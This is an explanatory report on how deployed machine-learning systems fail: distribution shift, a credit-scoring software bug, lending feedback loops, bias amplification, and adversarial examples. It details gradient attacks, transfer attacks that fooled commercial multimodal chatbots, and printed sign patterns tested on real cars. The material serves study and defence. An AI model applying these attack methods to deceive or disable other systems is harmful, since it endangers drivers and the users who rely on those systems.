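# Unexpected real-world behaviours of machine-learning systems: adversarial examples, software interactions and bias feedback loops

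## What changes when a model leaves the laboratory

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of written rules. A developer collects examples, picks a type of mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and runs an algorithm that sets those numbers so that the function closely reproduces the examples. The finished function is the model. It turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a typed question, into a prediction, a text or an action.

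Models that do well in testing can still go wrong after release, and three of the causes are well studied. People design inputs that make the model err. Other software gives the model the wrong input or mishandles its output. A system's outputs can also shape the data it later learns from, so errors from one round of training carry into the next.

Seeing any of these behaviours requires looking at the whole deployed system, which includes the model, data collection, preprocessing, serving software, interface, users and retraining. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, illustrates this with an invented start-up that sells automatic transcription. Its founder's speech models beat the best published ones on test recordings. Then customers upload noisier audio than the research benchmarks contained, a botched model update causes a major outage, and one customer complains that the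 transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular are barely intelligible. The models still do as well as before on the original benchmark, and the team learns of such errors only when customers complain.

### Training, testing and the assumption underneath

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is on a single example, which practitioners call the loss. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 20 per cent chance of defaulting on a loan. One common loss is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. If the applicant repays, the loss is 0.04; if the applicant defaults, it is 0.64. Training searches for the function f with the smallest average loss over the n examples in hand:

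(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is what the lender knows about an applicant, y is the outcome and ℓ is the loss. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. But the lender wants a low average loss over all future applicants, which nobody can compute in advance.

A low average error on the training examples is, by itself, little evidence that a model has learned anything useful. Roth (2023) illustrates this with a table of seven borrowers that records whether each repaid a loan, along with traits such as whether they went to college, have a job or are tall. A program could store the table, return the right answer for those seven people and give one fixed answer for everyone else. Its training error would be zero, but it would have learned nothing about lending.

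Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the model's error on those. These held-out cases can stand in for future ones only if each example is an independent draw from one distribution, a condition that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*. A distribution describes which cases occur and how often (how many applicants are under 25, how many of those have missed a payment, how many of those default). If next year's applicants come from the same distribution, the error on a large held-out set will be close to next year's error. Otherwise, the test result describes a population the model no longer serves.

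*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that deployment often violates the assumption that training and deployment data come from the same distribution. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), production data violate it routinely, and minimising average loss does not account for this. Developers rely on the assumption anyway, partly because they lack an alternative. A programmer can check a tax calculation against the tax code, but no comparable document specifies the correct transcription of every possible recording. Kästner argues that developers therefore settle for a model that works well enough on average on some test data.

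### One loan, from application form to retraining

A loan-approval system is a convenient example of a model working within a larger system. The raw data are an application form and a credit file. Preprocessing software turns them into numbers the model can use, for instance by converting the date of the last missed payment into the number of months since then. The model uses these numbers to estimate the probability of default. Other software compares that probability with a threshold and approves or refuses the loan. For approved loans, the lender later records whether the borrower repaid, adds the outcome to the data and periodically retrains the model.

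The same-distribution assumption can fail at three points along this path. The first is the form. Applicants and brokers fill it in, and some of them will work out which answers raise the chance of approval. Nobody in the original training data was trying to get past this particular model. Average error is then a poor guide, because a person who searches for the model's mistakes will find them far more often than chance would suggest. If a model errs on one application in ten thousand, a fraudster who finds that application can keep submitting it, and the model will err every time. Inputs deliberately altered to cause such errors are called adversarial examples, and with some models the alteration can be very small.

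The software around a model can change its inputs or outputs. On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the largest credit-reporting agencies in the United States, changed some code on a server that ran scoring models. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), certain models used facts that depend on dates, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, and the new code calculated these from a fixed date instead of the current one. The fault lasted about three weeks. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) said that the information in people's credit reports had not changed, which is consistent with the fault being in the code that turned those records into model inputs. Tests of the models on correctly prepared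 held-out data could not have caught it.

The third failure comes from the lender's own decisions. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so each round of retraining uses data on people whom an earlier model had rated favourably. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem with unusual data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. In 66 per cent of these cases, the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39 per cent of the 39,579 applications accepted in the ordinary way. A working model should produce a gap in that direction, but the lender normally sees outcomes only for the second group, and it both trains and tests the next model on that group.

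Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that approved loans, observed repayment and retrained its model over 500 rounds. When they tested the model on past accepted customers, about 1.4 per cent of the loans it would approve appeared likely to go bad. On a fresh sample of all applicants, the figure was about 21 per cent. The simulated applicants came from the same distribution in every round, so the lender's selection of customers alone produced the gap. The model improved as data accumulated, but it remained worse than a model trained on all applicants, and the lender's own test did not show how much worse.

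### Distribution shift and bias

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model trained on and those it meets in use. If P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution in deployment, the model's average error under Q equals its average error under P plus an extra term due to the change in distribution. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between the error on a sample and the error under P. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that this bound does not cover the extra term, which can be controlled only by assuming something about how P and Q are related.

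Which assumptions still hold after a model is deployed depends on how the data has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines several kinds of shift, illustrated here with lending. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, perhaps because a marketing campaign brings in younger applicants, but a person with a given file is as likely to repay as before. Under label shift, the overall share of defaulters changes, but defaulters as a group look the same as before. Concept shift is more awkward for a lender because applicants look the same on paper but their likelihood of repaying has changed, as when a recession makes a once-safe kind of employment risky.

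A standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. Applicants who are rare in the old data but common in the new data then count for more. The correction cannot account for kinds of applicants who are absent from the old data. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a reweighted set of accepted borrowers still contains no information about the kinds of people the lender always refuses.

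Bias is a systematic error, which consistently leans in one direction and so does not average out as data accumulate. The lender's view of its applicants is biased in this sense. The word also covers errors that fall unequally on groups of people, and a model can either inherit such errors from its data or amplify them. Suppose the historical records show a default rate of 30 per cent in one district and 20 per cent in another, and the higher figure partly reflects how past staff recorded late payments. A model that predicts default for 30 per cent and 20 per cent of applicants has inherited the bias, while one that predicts it for 40 per cent and 15 per cent has amplified it. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) places the step from data to models within a longer path that starts with social structures and leads from models back to society.

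In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested when the second kind of error appears. They split the classes in standard image collections at random into "positive" and "negative", then inverted some of the pictures. Inversion served as an artificial group, and they could set exactly how strongly it was correlated with either label. The models showed no amplification when the data had no bias, but they consistently exaggerated the link between group and label at intermediate levels of bias. This happened mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Models with very little capacity were among those that amplified bias most, probably because they relied on whichever feature was easiest to extract.

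The training and test images in these experiments came from the same distribution, so a model can amplify bias without any distribution shift. Even if a developer correctly assumes that data in use will come from the same distribution as the training data, the model can still be more biased than the data it learned from. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that amplification is measured relative to the bias in the training data. A model with zero amplification may therefore fully reproduce an injustice present in that data.

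### Failures with and without an adversary

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), the best-known attempt to classify such failures, divides them by intent. A failure is intentional when an adversary causes it in pursuit of a goal, and unintentional when the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The paper lists eleven intentional modes and six unintentional ones. It is for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, and Microsoft, which employed two of its writers, built the scheme into its process for developing secure software.

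The scheme lists altered inputs as intentional failures, both as digital changes to an input and as physical objects. The unintentional list includes natural adversarial examples, which fool a model although nobody has tampered with them. Faults in surrounding software are harder to place, because the scheme includes them only when an attacker exploits them, for instance by sending a corrupt image that triggers a bug in a software library. The Equifax error had no attacker, and it hardly fits the definition of an unintentional failure either, since that requires a formally correct output and a score computed from the wrong date isn't formally correct.

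The same is roughly true of feedback loops. The one clear case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, where users deliberately corrupted it. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify this as poisoning, an intentional attack on training data. A lender that retrains its model on its own approvals has no adversary, so its loop is an unintentional failure. The closest categories are distributional shift and incomplete testing, but neither covers an environment that the system itself has changed. Adversarial inputs therefore seem mostly intentional, while software faults and feedback loops seem mostly accidental, though attackers can also exploit them.

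Later work has filled part of the gap. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents in production systems by the boundary between components at which each began, and identifies 23 failure modes. They include cascades of timeouts when one service waits for another, and data that change type between programs. The collection only includes incidents involving at least two interacting AI components, so its counts cannot be used to compare how common such faults are with how common plain model errors are. Intent is still one of three headings in the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls perhaps the most prominent example. The other two are who or what caused the harm and when.

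### "Unexpected", and how much the evidence can bear

Here, a behaviour is "unexpected" if the developer's tests did not reveal it, even if many people might have foreseen it. For example, any experienced programmer could have imagined a date error on a scoring server.

Whether a failure is unexpected depends on what was tested. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. A developer who had tested only adults in sunshine would not have discovered the failure with children until the car was on the road. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to have found every failure, because a search can find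 only failures that occur in the scenarios it covers.

Evidence about such behaviour comes in four grades. One is proof, which is certain given its premises, but those premises may not describe any real lender, driver or reader.

A simulation, or an experiment on a model that researchers train for the purpose, can show that a mechanism works and what strengthens it, but is less useful for estimating how large the effect will be in practice. In the simulated lending loop of Kozodoi and colleagues, testing on accepted customers misjudged the rate of bad loans by about 20 percentage points. When they repeated the comparison on Monedo's real applications, the typical error was 3.6 points. The effect appeared in both, but relying on the simulation alone would have led to a large overestimate.

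Tests on commercial products come closer to practice, since the researchers did not build the systems they test. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite one in which researchers sent 1,150 queries to BigML, a company that hosts models for customers, and within ten minutes had copied a model that rates credit risk. Such a result shows that an outsider can attack a real service, but not that anyone has done so for gain. Monedo's random approvals also belong in this group, as an experiment inside a working business.

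Incidents are events that have caused harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, while "hazards" are events that could plausibly lead to such harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adopts these definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An incident is evidence that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but the damage is often disputed. The CFPB found that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms because of the coding error. Equifax maintained that only a small number might have received a different credit decision, and accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

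Incident records do not give rates either. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, according to a count cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Nobody knows how many systems ran without incident over the same period. Definitions also differ on whether near misses count, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

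## How small changes to an input cause large errors

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it with near-total confidence after a change too small for a person to notice. Similar errors occur in speech recognition, question answering and malware detection, but most research uses images because a small change to a picture is easy to define. A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point.

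Call this list x, its correct label y, and the list of changes an attacker makes δ. Usually no single number may change by more than a small amount ε. Mathematicians write this limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change in the list. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If a model classifies a picture x correctly but gets x + δ wrong, where δ is a small change, then x + δ is an adversarial example. Some researchers limit the Euclidean length of δ, written ‖δ‖₂, which lets an attacker change a few pixel values by a lot. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Researchers can only try the attacks they have, so measured robust accuracy may be too high but is never too low.

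The limit on the size of the change is meant to keep the correct label the same, and it makes scores comparable. Real attackers don't have to stay within it. They may put stickers on a road sign, hide instructions in text that a language model processes, or exploit the software that resizes an image.

### The first findings

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a label of their choice. AlexNet, a leading object-recognition network of the time, labelled a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that left them looking just like the originals. The search succeeded for every picture and network they tried.

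Random noise did much less damage than designed changes. When noise made images of handwritten digits hardly readable to a person, about half were still classified correctly, whereas none were after designed changes about one-sixteenth as large. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling would almost never hit. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples are common and lie in broad regions, and showed how to make one with a single calculation.

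### Following the gradient

That calculation is the fast gradient sign method. It starts from the gradient of the loss, a list g that gives, for each number in the picture, how quickly the loss rises as that number increases. Training already computes gradients, though with respect to the model's adjustable numbers instead of the picture's. For small changes, the loss is close to a straight-line estimate:

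ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ≈ ℓ(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term in the sum depends on only one change, so the attacker can maximise each term separately by setting δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. The altered picture is then x + ε·sign(g), and the estimated loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

The straight-line estimate gets worse further from x. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps. It moves each number by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, resets any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value, computes a new gradient and repeats:

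xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ))

Π is the resetting step, called a projection. The search usually starts from a random point within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried both methods on a network they had trained to resist attack. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the one-step method and 45.8 per cent after 20 smaller steps. They also ran the repeated method from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures, and the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better.

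Small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's output. A colour picture of 32 by 32 points consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds the results into a score s, and reports a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 gives 88 per cent confidence. An attacker then changes every number by 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. Each change lowers the score by less than 0.002, but all 3,072 act in the same direction. The score therefore falls by about 4.8, to −2.8, and confidence drops to about 6 per cent.

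If the attacker chooses the signs at random, the changes mostly cancel. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score moves by about 0.09 and confidence stays close to 88 per cent. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the designed change moves the score by εmn and the random one by roughly εm√n. The designed change therefore moves the score about √n times as far, which is 55 times in this case and more for larger pictures.

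### Why the errors exist

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks fail for the same reason. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and many small changes to the input can then add up as they do in the example. The success of the one-step attack supports this. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, the attack raised one network's error rate on test images from about 1 per cent to 89.4 per cent, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. A very non-linear type of network, which is confident only near typical examples, had an error rate of 55.4 per cent under the attack, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2 per cent.

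Near-linearity cannot be the whole explanation for adversarial examples. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each, bending only at the boundaries. If the explanation were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different ones, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Small effects may still add up across these bends.

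Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the label times the feature is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a model will learn from useful patterns that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse.

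Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a different class, then gave it that class as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the model classified 63.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for ordinary training.

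In a second version of the experiment, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on visible content would learn to be consistently wrong. The model still scored 43.7 per cent, so any visible clues to the right class that survived the relabelling are unlikely to explain much of the result. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify normal pictures.

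Later work disputes how far this explanation applies. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a new model learns nothing useful from some adversarial examples, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if the hidden features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the seemingly alien patterns are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

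A shortage of training data is another possible explanation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed two classes that each form a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. The overlap between the clouds was set so that one example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1 per cent error. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, keeping the error that low can take a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, and the paper proved that no learning method can do much better. For a fixed ε, four times as many dimensions require about twice as many examples.

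The proof concerns clouds of points, and photographs may behave differently. When Schmidt and colleagues analysed inputs that are purely black or white, a simple rounding step removed the need for extra data. But their experiment on CIFAR-10 fits the theory, because a network trained to resist attacks resisted them on almost all its training pictures and only 47 per cent of new ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also cites evidence that more training pictures, and better synthetic ones, improve robust accuracy.

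More recent work again considers how many small effects can add up. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap, which is called superposition. The features seldom interfere much because few are present in any one picture, and the network can learn thresholds that suppress the remaining interference. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), an attacker can arrange the input so that many slight interferences add up in the same direction. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this in toy models and image classifiers. Its experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a model vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

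These explanations are more compatible than the papers' titles make them sound. Small changes to many inputs add up, which accounts for the size of the effect. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence about which directions of change an attack exploits. Lack of data helps explain why training a network to resist attacks works much better on the pictures used in training than on new ones.

### Transfer between models

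A white-box attacker knows a model's internals and can compute its gradient. A black-box attacker cannot, but can build adversarial examples against another model and hope they also work on the target. Such transfer surprised Szegedy and colleagues. Digits altered to fool one network made a smaller network err 20.3 per cent of the time, while stronger random noise caused it no errors. Digits altered to fool the smaller network made the larger one err only 6.6 per cent of the time.

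Adversarial examples made for one model can also fool others, which suggests that they do not exploit the quirks of a single network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. In their test, a deep network and a simple linear model chose the same wrong label for 84.6 per cent of the adversarial examples that fooled both. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to the hidden features, which any model can learn from similar data. They trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures and found, as their explanation predicts, that the original model's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these pictures.

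### Training against attacks

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which includes attacks in the training process. Instead of the model with the lowest average loss on the examples as they are, the developer looks for the one with the lowest average loss after an attacker has done its worst:

minimise over f the average of [ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training is a min-max problem, in which the attack tries to maximise the model's error while training tries to minimise it. A developer takes a batch of pictures, uses projected gradient descent to alter them in ways that increase the current model's error, and updates the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The developer then repeats this with the next batch. With ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

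To protect a network against strong attacks, adversarial training has to use a strong attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with the one-step method and reduced their network's error under that attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the permitted change to the input (ε) is large, networks trained this way resist the narrow set of examples the one-step method produces but not those produced by the repeated method. The network also has to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the repeated method, the networks assigned every picture to the same class.

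Even when it works, adversarial training makes a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design across four standard tests. The robust models' accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. One would expect this loss if ordinary models get some of their accuracy from patterns that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues point out, however, that for some data a model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

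Image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples do not necessarily categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reported this result after examining four strong adversarially trained classifiers and 17 others.

### Failed defences and proven ones

Many other defences seemed to work when they were published but later failed. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient that an attack needs but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a simple case in classifiers for voting ballots. The models were so confident that the computer's rounding made some gradients exactly zero. An attack that follows the gradient can't tell how to change the input when the gradient is zero, so the models appeared robust. A different loss function restored the gradient.

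An adapted attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied such attacks to defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression method held up well against attacks that used its own gradients, but the classifier's accuracy collapsed when the attacker calculated gradients through a smooth approximation of the compression step. Methods that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy, so some defences of this kind do offer real protection. A developer who runs only standard attacks can't tell whether a defence will withstand adapted ones.

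Researchers responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable scored significantly lower on this stricter test. AutoAttack is now the standard test, but because its attacks are fixed, somebody could design a defence that works only against those four.

A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. The proof is simple for the linear classifier above, but rarely for deep networks. No change within 8/255 can move the linear classifier's score by more than 4.8, so any picture with a higher score is safe from every attack within that limit, including attacks not yet invented.

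Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, avoids this problem by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, no change δ with Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this length is about 0.32. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers has a length of about 1.74, so the guarantee does not cover it. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to classify. The method guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong.

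### The best scores so far

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that nearly all ordinarily trained image classifiers fall below 10 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models trained to resist such attacks. Bunzel's review of July 2026 gives the top entry for each of RobustBench's four tests. The ImageNet test uses larger photographs in 1,000 classes and a smaller ε.

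| Test | Limit on the change | Top robust model, unaltered pictures | Top robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per number | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations in its internal signals around their average values. No entry on the leaderboard is newer than 2024.

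Earlier progress was faster, with the best CIFAR-10 score under the 8/255 limit rising from 44 to 71 per cent in about six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). The paper also reports that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74 per cent with 300 million synthetic images. Extrapolating from many smaller training runs, they predicted that scores would level off near 90 per cent. Matching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

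People would also score only about 90 per cent on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about a tenth of all attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. For example, an attacked picture of a horse may no longer look like a horse. The study was small, but it suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the test, because changes within the 8/255 limit can alter the correct answer.

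### Models that read images and text

Chatbots that accept pictures use an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into numbers the language model can use. Many use a version of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions. The original CLIP has no robustness to changes of 2/255 or 4/255, according to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026). The paper's method retrains the encoder on adversarial examples and puts it back into the larger system, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole system.

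Outsiders cannot compute gradients for closed commercial models, but they can design altered images to fool public versions of CLIP and rely on those images to fool the closed models too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an altered picture of a woman that several public CLIP models represent much like a picture of a man. When shown the original and altered pictures side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 described them as two different people and cited their apparent genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking made the same mistake.

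Measured success rates are lower than this example might suggest. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) used three ordinary image classifiers to build attacks on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest earlier method reduced the five models' average accuracy from 79.2 to 56.8 per cent, and the new method reduced it further. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), simple transfer works less well on closed models because they differ more from the public models that attackers start with. The paper's attack on GPT-5.4 therefore combined several source models and varied the pictures during the search.

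Attacks built on several source models can succeed much more often than attacks built on one, probably because a change that fools all of them exploits something they have in common. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks built on one model succeeded against GPT-4o 13 to 16 per cent of the time. With two source models the rate was 41 per cent, and adding more raised it only to 45. The success rate also depends on the target's encoder. The same attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time on a CLIP encoder and 39 to 52 per cent on three others.

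Attacks built for one model can also fail almost completely on others. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) attacked four models that screen pictures and text for unsafe content, to make them reject harmless pictures. The attacks succeeded 75.6 to 85.9 per cent of the time on the model they were built for, but only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent on the other three, which had different encoders.

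## Altered objects and commercial driving systems

An attacker who edits a digital picture controls every number the model receives, but on a road an attacker can only change an object, such as a stop sign, which the car's own camera then photographs. Most research on physical attacks targets traffic-sign recognition, in which a camera behind the windscreen reads signs and the car displays them to the driver. Some more automated cars also act on the signs. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer traffic-sign recognition, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

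### What a printed pattern has to survive

Printers can't reproduce every colour, and sunlight and shadow alter the printed colours further. A road sign's apparent shape changes with the viewing angle, and a distant sign covers too few pixels to show fine detail. A pattern that fools a system in one photograph may therefore fail in the next. In 2017 some researchers concluded that physical attacks on self-driving cars were not a concern, as Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) recall in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*.

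Attackers deal with this by designing the pattern for many conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation. Let T be a random change of view, such as a tilt combined with dimmer light and a smaller image. The attacker looks for the change δ to the sign that solves

minimise over δ: [ average over T of ℓ(f(T(x + δ)), y′) ] + λ × (size of δ)

Here y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants, so a low loss means a successful attack. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours a faint pattern over a reliable one.

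Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, drew 32 new random views at every step of the search, so over 3,000 steps the pattern had to work across 96,000 views. They also penalised any colour other than grey, because grey smudges on a black-and-white speed-limit sign can pass for wear or sun damage.

Physical patterns still have to be much stronger than the invisible changes in digital attacks. Ji, Hu and colleagues (*The Outline of Deception*, 2025) explain that the changes must remain effective after a camera captures them. They also kept every colour value between 32 and 223 on the usual 0–255 scale, because printers often reproduce the extremes inaccurately.

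### Stickers in 2018, a real car in 2019

The best-known physical attack used black-and-white stickers on stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues first used them against models that classify a picture of a sign, then in 2018 against detectors, which must also find the sign in a wider scene. Wang and colleagues give the detector attack's reported success rate as 63.5 per cent on a model the attackers knew and 18.9 per cent on other models. The 2018 work did not include tests on a commercial car.

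Morgulis and colleagues tested a commercial driving system the following year. They had no access to the car's software, so they designed altered speed-limit signs to fool their own classifier and relied on some of them also fooling the car, though they expected fewer than 5 per cent to do so. To avoid printing hundreds of useless signs, they showed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed the screen from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 designs fooled this classifier from more than 90 per cent of the positions at which it could read the unaltered sign. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove the car past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

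Around 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. These signs were a small selection of the most promising designs, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an untested design would work. Morgulis and colleagues also counted a sign as a success if it made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. They counted an altered sign as a failure if the car ignored it, although an attacker may want to hide a sign from the car. The experiment showed that a commercial system could be vulnerable, but it involved only one car.

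### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang and colleagues presented a much broader test at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands, and withheld the names under an agreement with the manufacturers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. For each pairing they tried three published attacks that hide a sign, building each attack once on each of two public models. This gave 30 combinations, and they drove past each altered sign three times.

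The attack worked on all three drives in two of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against models other than the one used to design the attack.

| Hiding attack | Reported success on other models | Successful combinations on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
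| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations both hid a stop sign from the same car, which still read altered speed-limit signs correctly. Four other combinations aimed at that car's stop-sign recognition failed. One of the successful combinations used the attack with the lowest reported success rate of the three. The attack with the highest rate, which had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed every time. An attacker would have had little basis for predicting which attack would work on which car.

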